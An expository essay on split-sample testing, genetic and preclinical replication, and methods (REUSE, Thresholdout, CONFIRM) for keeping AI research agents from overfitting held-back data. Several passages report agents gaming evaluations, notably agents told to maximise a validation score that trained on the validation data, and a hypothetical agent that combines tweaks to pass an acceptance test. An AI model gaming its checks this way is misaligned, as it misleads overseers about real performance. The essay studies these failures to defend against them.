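Suppose a study divides 400 participants into two equal groups and measures 40 outcomes that a treatment might change. The treatment has a real effect on four of them, each with a standardized difference of 0.3 (the group averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations). For simplicity, assume the outcomes are independent.

With N people in two equal groups, the test statistic for a real effect of size d varies around d√(N/4), with a standard deviation of 1. The power of the test, or its chance of detecting the effect, is therefore very nearly

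Φ(d√(N/4) − z),

where z is the significance threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The first approach is to test all 40 outcomes on everyone. The expected test statistic for a real effect is 0.3 × √100 = 3. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125 and a threshold of about 3.23. The chance of detecting each real effect is then Φ(−0.23), or 41%, so the study finds 4 × 0.41 ≈ 1.6 real effects on average.

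Now split the participants into two halves of 200. The expected statistic falls to 0.3 × √50 ≈ 2.12. If the researcher screens the first half at the 5% level, where the threshold is 1.96, each real effect has a 56% chance of getting through. About 2.3 real effects pass, along with 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false ones, so there are roughly four candidates. Testing four candidates in the second half means a level of 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and a threshold of about 2.50, which a real effect passes 35% of the time. The whole procedure finds

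4 × 0.56 × 0.35 ≈ 0.8

real effects, half as many as before.

The comparison slightly favors the full-sample tests, which in this example have a 4.4% chance of producing any false positive, against about 2% for splitting. The researcher can also recover a little power by making the second test one-sided, with a threshold of 2.24, because the first half shows the direction of each effect. That raises the average to about 1.0, still well short of 1.6.

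So a researcher who can list all 40 candidates beforehand should do so and test them on everyone. But suppose the researcher would have thought of only ten. Registering those ten and testing them on everyone gives a 58% chance of detecting each real effect on the list. If the ten are no better than a random draw from the 40, the list contains one real effect on average, and the researcher detects about 0.6 on average, fewer than by splitting the sample. Registering ten candidates beats splitting only if they include more than about a third of the real effects. In an open-ended search, the candidates may be subgroups, curves or combinations of variables that nobody could have written down, so there is no number to divide 0.05 by. Splitting still works in such a search, although it lowers the chance of detecting each real effect.

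### How much to hold back

Fafchamps and Labonne studied this trade-off by calculation and simulation. In their main set-up, only one of 100 possible effects is real, and a registered plan can test ten. With a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, splitting the sample did better than the plan in samples above about 700 people if the plan had a 25% chance of including the real effect, and in samples of more than 2,300 if that chance was 75%. At that effect size, splitting had well over 80% power with 3,000 people, but an effect of 0.1 required 10,000 or more.

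They found that an even split gave more power than 30/70 or 70/30 at every sample size they tried. The exact share may not matter much, since in the worked example, using 40% of the participants for the search instead of 50% changes the average number of discoveries by less than 0.05. They also found that screening at 5% was slightly better than at 10%, because a looser screen lets through more false candidates, which means a stricter correction later. That result depends partly on their assumption that nearly all the candidates are false. They don't want researchers to follow the screen mechanically, because an important effect that narrowly missed the threshold may deserve a test, while a significant but uninteresting one may not.

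The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder, in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (2017), reported that an improved split design could yield about 90% as many discoveries as the best registered plan when all the hypotheses are equally promising. The worked example yields far fewer because its sample is small for the effects being tested. When some hypotheses are more promising than others, Anderson and Magruder favour a hybrid, in which researchers register the most promising ones and test them on the full sample, then split the sample to find and confirm others.

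Fafchamps and Labonne also like this combination, but they would let researchers see the full-sample results for the registered hypotheses when they receive their half of the data. Anyone with both could work out the results for those outcomes in the held-back half, and could guess at the results for related outcomes. Releasing all the full-sample results at the end would be safer.

The method also needs data that the researchers can't already have seen. This is feasible when a survey firm, company or government agency holds the data and can send out half, but not when the dataset is public and anyone can download it. Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting when the treatment is so expensive that the sample has to be small.

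### Discovery and replication cohorts in genetics

Geneticists often get their second sample from a different group of people. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test very large numbers of genetic variants for association with a disease or trait in a discovery cohort, then check the most promising associations in a replication cohort.

Geneticists had good reason to become strict about confirming associations. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, recall that most associations reported before genome-wide studies failed to replicate, partly because researchers had used ordinary significance thresholds for very unlikely hypotheses. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million variants really affect a trait. The odds against any one variant are 99,999 to 1. To reach odds of 3 to 1 in favour, the data would have to be about 300,000 times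 more probable if the association is real than if it isn't. The field settled on a threshold of p < 5 × 10⁻⁸.

A second cohort didn't help much while researchers could change what they were testing. One team would report an association with a particular variant, and the next team, which hadn't measured that variant, would find an association with a nearby one and call it a replication. A team that checks enough nearby variants is likely to find an association by chance. Kraft and colleagues call this "moving the goalposts". They want the second team to test the same variant, or a near-perfect stand-in, with the same statistical model. An increased risk from the opposite version of the gene doesn't count as a replication unless the team can show why the direction should differ between the two populations.

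Effects also tend to shrink in the second cohort. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, attribute this to the winner's curse. Chance has often inflated the estimates that pass a threshold, and that inflation doesn't carry over to a new sample. In the worked example, the real effects that pass the first half have an average estimated size of about 0.40, but their true size is 0.30. A researcher who planned a new confirmatory study around 0.40 would recruit little more than half the people needed.

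The replication rate of discoveries is hard to establish from published papers. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, identified 332 studies of measurable traits such as height that had attempted replication, but most didn't report enough data to judge the result. Discoveries in the rest replicated less often than expected, even after a correction for the winner's curse. Part of the shortfall arose because some papers reported the largest number of people tested for any variant instead of the number tested for each one. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, also found that the winner's curse often wasn't enough to explain replication rates, and they also modeled differences between the studies.

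In two-stage genetic association studies, researchers test all the variants in some people and only the promising ones in the others. According to Kraft and colleagues, the main reason for doing this is to save money on genotyping. Testing every variant in everyone would be more powerful, but it would cost more. Joint analysis is a compromise in which researchers screen variants in the first sample, then test the promising ones on both samples combined. Pan, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*, describe it as widely used because analysing the stages separately often loses efficiency.

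Since the final test reuses the data used to pick the survivors, the correction has to cover every original candidate. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* applies this correction to 3,205 genes and cites earlier work showing that it roughly preserves the overall error rate. In the worked example, joint analysis with a correction for all 40 candidates would find about 1.4 real effects, and the researcher would need to measure only the four or so survivors in the second half. Geneticists can use this method because they can count their variants, but someone who browsed freely through the first half couldn't.

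Splitting a sample can cause researchers to miss real genetic associations. *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018) compares two studies that searched UK Biobank, a large British research database, for genetic variants that affect how the heart responds to exercise. One team used all its data for discovery. The other put about 40,000 people in a discovery set and 27,000 in a replication set, and also analysed everyone together. Only half of the regions of the genome that were significant in the combined data had been significant in the discovery set, and many hadn't even passed the looser cut-off for a second test. Two of the missed regions had already been linked to resting heart rate in an independent dataset, so they were probably real. Huffman says the second team's choice of statistical model may have contributed to the misses.

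### Two stages for animal research

Two-stage proposals for animal research address a different problem, that researchers testing possible drugs face far more targets, compounds and doses than they could study thoroughly. In *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014) argue that exploration should therefore be sensitive, so that it misses few treatments that work, and confirmation should be specific, so that few useless treatments reach patients.

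Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate treatments work. An exploratory stage that catches 90% of these and wrongly passes 10% of the others will produce 9 real leads and 99 false ones. The false leads outnumber the real ones mainly because so few treatments work, rather than because the science is bad. If a confirmatory stage then detects 90% of the real leads and passes 1% of the false ones, about eight real treatments and one false one remain. Exploring first also saves animals. If an exploratory experiment takes 10 animals and a confirmatory one takes 60, the two stages use about 16,500 animals, whereas running the confirmatory experiment on all 1,000 candidates would use 60,000.

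In *No publication without confirmation* (2017), Mogil and Macleod turned this into a proposal for a new kind of paper that would report both exploration and confirmation. The original laboratory would explore without significance thresholds, showing its data points and using just enough animals to be confident of an effect's direction, but it would still have to report all its animals and avoid biased methods. An independent laboratory would then test the central hypothesis in a "preclinical trial", with a protocol fixed in advance, a threshold of p < 0.01 and, by their estimate, about six times as many animals as usual. A treatment that might soon go into human trials would also need a third study, across several sites, to test whether it works in animals of different ages, sexes and strains.

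Mogil and Macleod expect this to make explorers more careful. A laboratory can now publish a lucky result and leave others to discover the problem. Under their system the laboratory would face the test itself, so it would have a reason to try to disprove its own idea early. That seems right, but the reward would still depend on the results. If papers are meant to report confirmed hypotheses, a team whose idea fails has presumably lost much of the value of its paper. Mogil and Macleod hope that the confirming laboratories, which would earn fees or authorship either way, will help get null results published, though they list publication bias among the problems their proposal doesn't fix. Fafchamps and Labonne's version handles this better, because the journal accepts the paper before the second stage.

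### When a second sample is missing or misleading

Kraft and colleagues note that the first study of a rare condition such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, may use nearly all the available DNA samples, leaving too few for a replication. They would instead accept a combined analysis of several teams' studies, provided that the evidence is strong and consistent across them. For cases where a full replication is impossible, Liley (2018), in *Combining controls can improve power in two-stage association studies*, proposes comparing the original patients with a new set of healthy people. This partial check can expose a fluke or fault in the original comparison group, but not a fluke among the patients.

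Huffman would also count biological evidence, such as a variant's known effect on a relevant gene, as an "interim silver standard" while geneticists wait for large enough cohorts. This is reasonable for choosing what to study next but weaker as confirmation, because someone who searches enough databases after finding a variant has a good chance of finding a plausible story about it.

Random halves of one dataset also share its biases, so splitting protects only against chance findings. If the staff who scored the outcomes in the worked example knew who had received the treatment and scored those people generously, the false effect would appear in both halves. Huffman makes the same point about biobanks, where the same people collected, processed and checked both halves. Bias is a serious danger in genetics because the real effects are small. If the patients in a study have somewhat different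 ancestry from the healthy group, variants that are common in their ancestral population can seem to cause the disease. Kraft and colleagues say that such biases can be about as large as the effects of common variants. They want replications in other studies with similar but not identical populations, and they warn that even consistent results can reflect a bias that many studies share.

Using different people or laboratories makes a failure to replicate harder to interpret, since the effect itself may differ. For example, a genetic variant that only marks the position of the true cause in one population may not mark it in another. Kraft and colleagues therefore recommend replicating first in people of similar ancestry before testing other populations. They think that failure in a large follow-up usually discredits the original claim. Without a rule like this, a team could explain away any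 failure by pointing to a difference between the samples.

Animal researchers have the same difficulty. Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies*, cite a review which found that studies across several laboratories often produce smaller effects than exploratory studies in one laboratory, and often have null or mixed results. Some of the original effects were probably due to chance, but others may be real and depend on conditions in the original laboratory. A confirmatory study that changes the animals' age, sex and housing at once can show that an effect isn't robust without showing which change mattered.

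Splitting a sample helps least when exploration changes the concepts or instruments. Kimmelman and colleagues point out that exploratory laboratories often develop their measurements while they test their treatments. Standard tests of cancer drugs, for instance, are almost useless for drugs aimed at cancer stem cells, and researchers haven't agreed on what to use instead. A negative result may mean that the drug failed, that the test was wrong, or that a student hadn't yet mastered the technique. If a team discovers halfway through that it has been measuring the wrong thing, the held-back half contains the wrong measurements too. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't have confirmed their discovery with held-back recordings of cells responding to spots, because they needed new recordings with lines. Here the team has to collect the second sample after the first, once it knows what to measure.

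New data cost money, and it isn't obvious who should pay. Mogil and Macleod suggest specialist laboratories or shared facilities, supported by governments and companies that have lost billions of dollars on disappointing clinical trials. They expect the savings to exceed the costs, which is plausible, but they give no budget. The largest attempt that Rotter and colleagues describe is a German government programme that funded 17 confirmatory projects, each with a main animal experiment in at least two laboratories. Every laboratory needed its own animal permit, and the authorities were wary of anything that looked like a large replication. Only one of the 12 projects in the first round had a designated study coordinator, and in nine the lead scientist did the planning and coordination.

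The researchers also found that some editors and reviewers dismissed confirmatory work as lacking novelty. Rotter and colleagues recommend registered reports, which would suit these studies well because the hypothesis, outcome and analysis are already fixed. But a journal's promise to publish doesn't pay for the animals. As of January 2026, the mid-term review of the *Stroke Action Plan for Europe 2018–2030 (SAP-E)* was still calling for confirmatory animal studies as a missing step between small exploratory experiments and trials in patients.

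## Reusing held-back data when an agent keeps searching

A split sample gives a fair test of whatever the researcher chose before opening the held-back part. A person might open it once per project, but a research agent can run hundreds of rounds. If the agent learns how each idea did on the held-back data, those results shape its next idea. After this adaptive reuse, the test is no longer guaranteed to be fair, because the agent's choices depend on the data that are supposed to test them.

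*cua-speedrun* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a small example. The researchers wanted to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks by running only 32 of them. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and had it search for a way to choose the 32 tasks and predict the full score. They tested each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring its error on the sixth, with each model held back in turn. The agent saw the error and revised its method. Over 34 methods, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00.

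Using fresh data in every round would solve the problem, but few projects would have enough. Dividing 10,000 held-back cases among 200 rounds leaves 50 per round. The margin of error on a measured success rate is then about 14 percentage points, compared with one point for all 10,000.

Another option is never to tell the agent how it did on the held-back data. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), agents look for ways to make the software that runs other agents cheaper to use. The researchers keep one benchmark out of the search and reject any candidate that fails on it, with no further attempts to improve it. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar rule. If held-out results guide a later revision, they count as feedback, and that revision needs new held-out data. Withholding the results is sound, but it leaves the agent with only development scores to guide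 its search. Ding and colleagues found that later gains on those scores didn't always carry over to the held-out benchmarks, so an agent could spend many rounds pursuing the wrong changes.

### How useless changes get accepted

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study agents that try to improve a system by repeatedly proposing changes and keeping those that score well. An agent makes what they call a false promotion when it keeps a change that brings no real improvement. They trace false promotions to picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting to earlier results.

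Picking the best of several candidates favours whichever was luckiest, and running more tests gives candidates more chances to pass by luck. Two hundred rounds of eight candidates make 1,600 tests, of which about 80 would pass at the 5% level even if no change made any real difference. Both problems would arise even with fresh data in every round, and adjusting for the number of tests corrects both.

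Adaptation is harder to correct for because the candidate picks up information about the held-back data. Suppose there are 1,000 held-back cases with yes-or-no labels that nobody can predict. An agent submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns only whether each set got more or less than half of the labels right. It flips every guess in the sets that did worse than half, so every set is now slightly better than chance on these cases. Then it takes a majority vote across the sets. The vote will get about 60% of the held-back labels right, but only 50% of any new ones. A score of 60% is more than six standard errors above chance, so it would still be statistically significant after correcting for 101 tests.

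### The reusable holdout

Computer scientists worked on this problem years before anyone built research agents. The theory appeared in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned it into a practical algorithm called Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and the held-back data:

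1. The analyst explores the training data without restriction and proposes something to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates the average on the training data and on the held-back data.
3. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that they agree.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the result fits quirks of the training data. The algorithm then gives the held-back average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

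The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's personal data. It limits how much any one record can affect the answers, which makes it difficult for an analyst to tailor a result to particular records. The protection weakens with each answer but still holds when later questions depend on earlier ones.

The number of questions an analyst can ask of *n* held-back cases grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than *n*². *The Generic Holdout* puts the limit for naive adaptive reuse at a number proportional to *n*. These are growth rates, so 1,000 cases don't necessarily allow a million overfitted results.

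Moritz Hardt, one of the inventors of the reusable holdout, saw it as an alternative to preregistration. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) calls preregistration "in general too restrictive" for modern data analysis and thinks attempts to limit what analysts do will fail. The reusable holdout instead limits what analysts can learn from the held-back data.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler protection based on counting. Suppose an analyst has learned only the answers to *k* yes-or-no questions from the held-back data. There are at most 2^*k* possible sets of answers, so the analyst could propose at most 2^*k* different analyses next. In principle, someone could list them all before touching the held-back data. A correction for the whole list therefore covers the analysis the analyst actually proposes, no matter how they used the answers.

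Twenty answers can come out in about a million ways, and dividing 0.05 by that number gives a threshold of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, the same as in genome-wide studies. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a one-sided test at this threshold needs a result about 5.3 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.6 for a single test at the 5% level. The vote in the guessing example would fail the test, because the agent received 100 answers and the vote would therefore have to be almost 12 standard errors above chance.

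### REUSE

The method that Sun and colleagues propose, REUSE, applies this counting argument to an agent that keeps modifying a system. Each round goes like this:

1. The agent proposes *K* changes to the current system, using development data as freely as it likes.
2. REUSE runs the current system and each changed version on the same held-back tasks.
3. It accepts a change only if the changed version wins clearly enough. If several do, it accepts the one with the largest average gain.
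4. The agent learns which change REUSE accepted, or that it rejected them all. It sees no scores and no results for individual tasks.

For tasks with a pass-or-fail result, step 3 uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If there are *M* of these, and the changed version passes *n*₊ of them, the p-value is the chance of getting at least *n*₊ heads in *M* tosses of a fair coin.

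The user chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of even one false promotion in the whole run. At round *t*, after *p* earlier acceptances, each comparison receives the share

δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)).

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways the *p* acceptances could have been distributed among the earlier rounds, and K^p is the number of ways REUSE could have chosen among the *K* candidates in the rounds with acceptances. Their product is the number of histories with *p* acceptances that the agent could have seen. The remaining factor of *K* covers the candidates in the current round. The weight w_t is 1 divided by t(t+1), which spreads α over the rounds *t*. The weight v_p is 1 divided by (p+1)(p+2), which spreads it over the possible numbers of earlier acceptances *p*. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the total error stays within α however long the run lasts.

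Take α = 0.05, round 10, two earlier acceptances and eight candidates. The weights are 1/110 and 1/12, there are 36 ways to place the two acceptances among nine rounds, and 8³ is 512. So

δ = 0.05 × (1/110) × (1/12) / (36 × 512) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹.

In the experiments, REUSE uses half of this for the test and half for a running lower bound on the total improvement, so the p-value has to be about 10⁻⁹ or less. If the two versions differ on 100 tasks, the changed version has to win at least 80 of them, compared with 59 for a single test at the 5% level.

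Sun and colleagues prove that some of this strictness is unavoidable for at least one broad class of acceptance rules. They consider an agent that attaches a worthless random tweak to each real improvement, and sizes the improvement so that the change will pass only if the tweak happens to suit the held-back data. Every acceptance is then correct, but the agent also learns which tweaks suit those data. It then combines those tweaks into a change with no real improvement, much like the majority vote in the guessing example. This change will very probably pass unless the threshold has risen fast enough with the number of acceptances. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't settle what every pass-or-fail rule needs.

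### Fewer false acceptances, and what they cost

To test REUSE, Sun and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improve a program that predicts forest type from data on terrain and soil. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They did 30 runs with 2,000 held-back examples and 30 with 10,000. To find out which accepted changes were real improvements, they used another 50,000 examples that none of the methods could query. The table shows REUSE and four of the seven rules they compared it with. Improvement means the final gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

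| Acceptance rule | False acceptances (2,000 examples) | Improvement | False acceptances (10,000 examples) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain, however small | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| The same, but building on any of the four best versions so far | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| A 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| A test corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
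| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The worst rule made false acceptances 20.7% of the time, while REUSE made none and achieved about as much improvement as the best of the other rules.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the harm done by adaptation. The rule corrected for 1,600 comparisons does not correct for adaptation, yet it made no false acceptances either. Even an uncorrected 5% test reduced the false acceptance rate to about 2%, so most false acceptances came from rules that accepted any gain. They also did limited damage, as the reused data overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points with the loosest rule in the table and 2,000 examples.

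REUSE also did well partly because it rarely consulted the held-back data. The search screened changes on development data first, and in ten further runs with 2,000 held-back examples, it queried them only 4.3 times per run on average. The number of queries strongly affects δ. If the agent submits one candidate at a time, *K* is 1, and a fourth query after three acceptances gets δ = 0.05 × (1/20) × (1/20), or about 0.0001. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that submitted one candidate in every round. It still made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000.

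The price of the guarantee is that REUSE misses small improvements. The smallest gain that it can reliably detect is roughly

Δ = √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n),

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ and *n* is the number of held-back tasks. With *d* at 10% and the δ from the worked example, this is about 4.5 percentage points for 2,000 tasks and 2 points for 10,000. An agent that made a long series of real half-point gains, and submitted each one separately, would probably have nearly all of them rejected. In the experiment the agent could build up a draft on the development data before submitting it, which may be why REUSE lost so little.

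### Why reused benchmarks hold up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years without any of these protections. This could have badly inflated their scores, but it mostly hasn't. When researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, scores dropped, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. A study of more than 100 competitions on the data-science site Kaggle also found little overfitting.

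Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) cite both studies in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* and propose an explanation. A successful machine learning strategy is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. Such a short list can hold little information about particular test cases. This explanation applies the earlier counting argument to the final strategy rather than to the answers received during the search.

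Research agents make the idea testable because, unlike people, they can start again with no memory of what they learned. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues had a Claude Opus agent improve models on eight datasets for tasks such as classifying images and modelling language. The agent saw its numerical score on validation data after each attempt. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent received only this summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model.

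It succeeded for 38 of 41 summaries, where success meant a score no more than 5% worse than the original. All three failures were on the two image-classification datasets. The summaries mattered, because agents given a blank one did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt. In a separate test with a language model, a 16-token summary was enough, but performance fell sharply at eight tokens, when the batch size and other settings no longer fitted in the summary.

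In their other experiment, the agent learned after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, its models did as well on unseen data as those from agents that saw the exact scores, or slightly better. So the exact scores seem to have been of little use.

One-bit answers also allow a guarantee like the one for REUSE. Bertran and colleagues limited the agent in advance to 50 attempts and seven improvements, so about 14 million different sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation cases, correcting for all of these sequences gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for the first model. A sharper calculation roughly halves the 4.7-point margin when accuracy is high.

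Sun and colleagues list this work among methods whose guarantees fail when candidates depend on the held-back data. That seems unfair, because its bound accounts for every sequence of answers. The real difference is that REUSE guarantees each step is an improvement, whereas Bertran and colleagues limit how far a model's reported accuracy can be from its true accuracy. Their agent still moves to a new model after any gain, however small.

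Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail by telling agents that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score and letting them open the validation data. For some datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points where an agent had reached a new best validation score, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. As predicted, these gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a summary, this time of up to 128 tokens. Failure to reproduce the result flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

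This is a promising check for a laboratory that runs agents, but the cheating in the experiment was blatant, and a summary might not remove subtler overfitting. A successful reproduction also certifies only the new agent's model. It suggests that the original strategy was simple, but it doesn't give a margin of error for the original model.

The explanation doesn't cover every search, either. In *cua-speedrun*, the agent overfitted severely after only 34 attempts. It was choosing 32 tasks out of 107, which can be done in about 10²⁷ ways, and it had only six models to test its choices on. By comparison, the validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 cases. Reuse is probably much safer when the data are plentiful and the agent is choosing among standard recipes.

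### Evidence first, reward second

When new data keep arriving, an agent can learn from all of them without any limit on what it sees. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, describe a way to do this in randomised experiments, where people or other units enter in batches and chance decides who gets a treatment. The agent looks for facts recorded before the treatment, such as a customer's past spending, that help to predict the outcome. Adjusting for them makes the estimate of the treatment's average effect more precise. Their rule, Lock Before Reveal, has four steps:

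1. The agent proposes new adjustments.
2. The system fixes its current analysis, along with a version that includes each proposal, using only earlier batches.
3. The next batch's outcomes arrive. The current analysis is applied to them, and the result enters the final estimate for good.
4. The same outcomes then show whether each proposal would have improved the predictions. Those that would have join the analysis for the next batch.

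Each batch is thus used first as evidence and then as a reward. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the statistic for batch *t* is T(y_t; φ(y₁, …, y_{t−1})), so the choice of analysis, φ, can depend on earlier batches but never on the batch being analysed.

A bad adjustment can't bias the estimate. Suppose that half of the people get the treatment, and that the fixed analysis predicts an outcome of m₁ for someone with the treatment and m₀ without it. If the person's actual outcome is Y, they contribute

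m₁ − m₀ + 2(Y − m₁) if treated, and m₁ − m₀ − 2(Y − m₀) if not.

The two cases are equally likely. Averaging them cancels both predictions and leaves the difference between the person's outcomes with and without the treatment, so bad predictions only add noise.

He and colleagues tested the rule on experiments with no real effect, using eleven language models and 240 experiments for each. When the models could try ten analyses on the full data and choose one to report, 11.1% of the results were false positives. The rate was 6.8% under Lock Before Reveal, close to the 7.5% for the models' first analysis, which they chose before seeing any outcomes. Both rates are above the expected 5%. Small batches may explain part of the excess, since the method's intervals are guaranteed to be valid only in large samples, but it may also be due to chance. In a larger check with 2,000 random assignments,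 the intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, as they should.

The rule also avoids most of the precision loss that comes from splitting the data. In experiments with a real effect, the agents' confidence intervals were 13–17% narrower than with no adjustment. When He and colleagues instead set aside three of the ten batches for the search and used the rest for the estimate, the intervals were 2–7% wider than with no adjustment, because losing those three batches widened them more than the search narrowed them.

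Unlike REUSE, this design needs a supply of new batches and a treatment assigned at random with known probabilities, and most exploratory datasets have neither.

### A fixed measure of success

All these guarantees assume that the agent has no other access to the held-back data. For REUSE, the data must have played no part in developing the agent, which is hard to ensure when a public dataset may have been in the language model's training data. Bertran and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, but note that their agents started with weak models and improved gradually, which would be odd if the agents had memorised the answers. They also banned pretrained models on ImageNet, and suggest that future tests use data collected after the language model's training ended.

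All of these methods also assume that someone has decided what counts as success. The reusable holdout is the most flexible, because the analyst can ask about a new quantity each time, as long as it can be calculated from the held-back records. REUSE requires one score and one population of tasks throughout. Bertran and colleagues give each agent a single metric, and in Lock Before Reveal the agent can change how it estimates the treatment effect but not which effect it estimates.

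These conditions suit an agent that is tuning a program, but they exclude much of what Feest and Devezer mean by exploration, in which researchers may revise the concepts they are measuring. The counting argument might still hold if the score changed partway through, provided the change depended only on the accept-or-reject decisions. But the improvements before and after the change would be on different scores, so they could not be added together as progress on one thing. If the agent in the forest experiment had concluded at round 100 that accuracy was the wrong measure because recognising rare types of forest mattered more, REUSE could still have guaranteed that every change accepted up to then had improved accuracy.

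## Fixing an agent's claim before the confirming data are read

REUSE and similar methods limit what an agent can learn from held-back data during its search. The alternative is to let the agent search other data freely and open the held-back data only after it has committed to one claim and one test. This is ordinary preregistration with an agent in place of the researcher, but few automated systems do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists registering the main comparison, calculating statistical power and disclosing every test among the checks that current systems "most often omit".

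### A locked plan and five fixed checks

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, apply the idea to brain imaging, where agents can already choose a dataset, run an analysis and write up the result. Their system, CONFIRM, separates running an analysis from deciding whether to report it:

1. The agent turns a question into a machine-readable plan. Suppose the question is whether dementia shrinks the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The plan names the measurement, the groups, the expected direction, the variables to adjust for, the datasets for discovery and replication, the number of tests and the criteria for passing.
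2. The software checks that the plan is complete and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the plan. It locks the plan before reading any outcome data.
3. Fixed code, which the agent can't influence, runs the analysis.
4. Five checks, called gates, decide whether the agent may report the claim.
5. The agent writes a summary, and the software discards any number that doesn't match the results.

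By default, a claim passes the gates if it meets these conditions:

- **Search history:** the result is still significant after a correction for every test tried. The software takes the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, those in the agent's log, and those the code actually ran.
- **Confounds:** the plan adjusts for any recorded difference in site, scanner, magnetic field strength or software that is associated with the group or trait under study.
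- **Power:** the study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect (0.3 standard deviations).
- **Stability:** at least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses agree. For a single brain measurement there are 24 of them.
- **Replication:** each of the replication datasets also shows a significant effect (p < 0.05) in the predicted direction.

Researchers choose one of three standards before they see results. The Screen standard uses only the first two gates, Replicate adds replication, and Full requires all five gates.

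To test the system, Wei and colleagues built 150 claims with deliberate flaws. In some, the patients and the healthy group came mostly from different scanning sites. Screen accepted 3% of the flawed claims and Full accepted none. Four other ways of deciding, including a single language model as judge and a panel of three, accepted 23–38%. Nearly all the language models' mistakes were on claims with mismatched sites, even though they had figures showing the mismatch.

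This is good evidence for fixed checks, but it provides little evidence about locking plans in advance, because all the methods judged the same locked plans. The flaws were also of the kinds the gates check for. Without the confound gate, Full would have accepted 24% of the flawed claims, but removing the correction for multiple tests made no difference. The advantage disappeared on 46 claims that Wei and colleagues labelled from published research. Full accepted 48% of the claims that the literature supports and 13% of those it doesn't, the same rates as the panel of language models. Some of those labels may be wrong, since published findings often are. In a larger set, Full rejected 59% of the literature-supported claims, and most of those failed to replicate in the second dataset.

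CONFIRM also allows exploration. When a claim fails a gate, the agent learns which one and can propose up to five new plans in each of three rounds. It can't change the scientific question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the pass criteria. In one case, the original claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Researchers had processed the scans with four versions of a program, and the version was related to age, but the original plan hadn't adjusted for version. The agent proposed two valid plans that did. Both passed, but CONFIRM treated them as exploratory until they passed again on data that the search hadn't used.

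Such successes were unusual. Starting from 215 rejected claims, the agent found 70 revised plans that passed on the search data. Only 17% of the plans that Wei and colleagues could test on fresh data passed again. That was still about twice the rate for agents that were told only that they had failed, or that had to criticise their own work.

### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers increasingly use language models as measuring instruments, for example to classify thousands of texts. Preregistration is weak protection here because anyone can run a released model in seconds. A researcher could find a prompt that gives the desired answer, register it, and run it again.

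*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, proposes using a model that nobody can have tried:

1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers all of these, along with rules for which future models are eligible. The rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply them to any new release.
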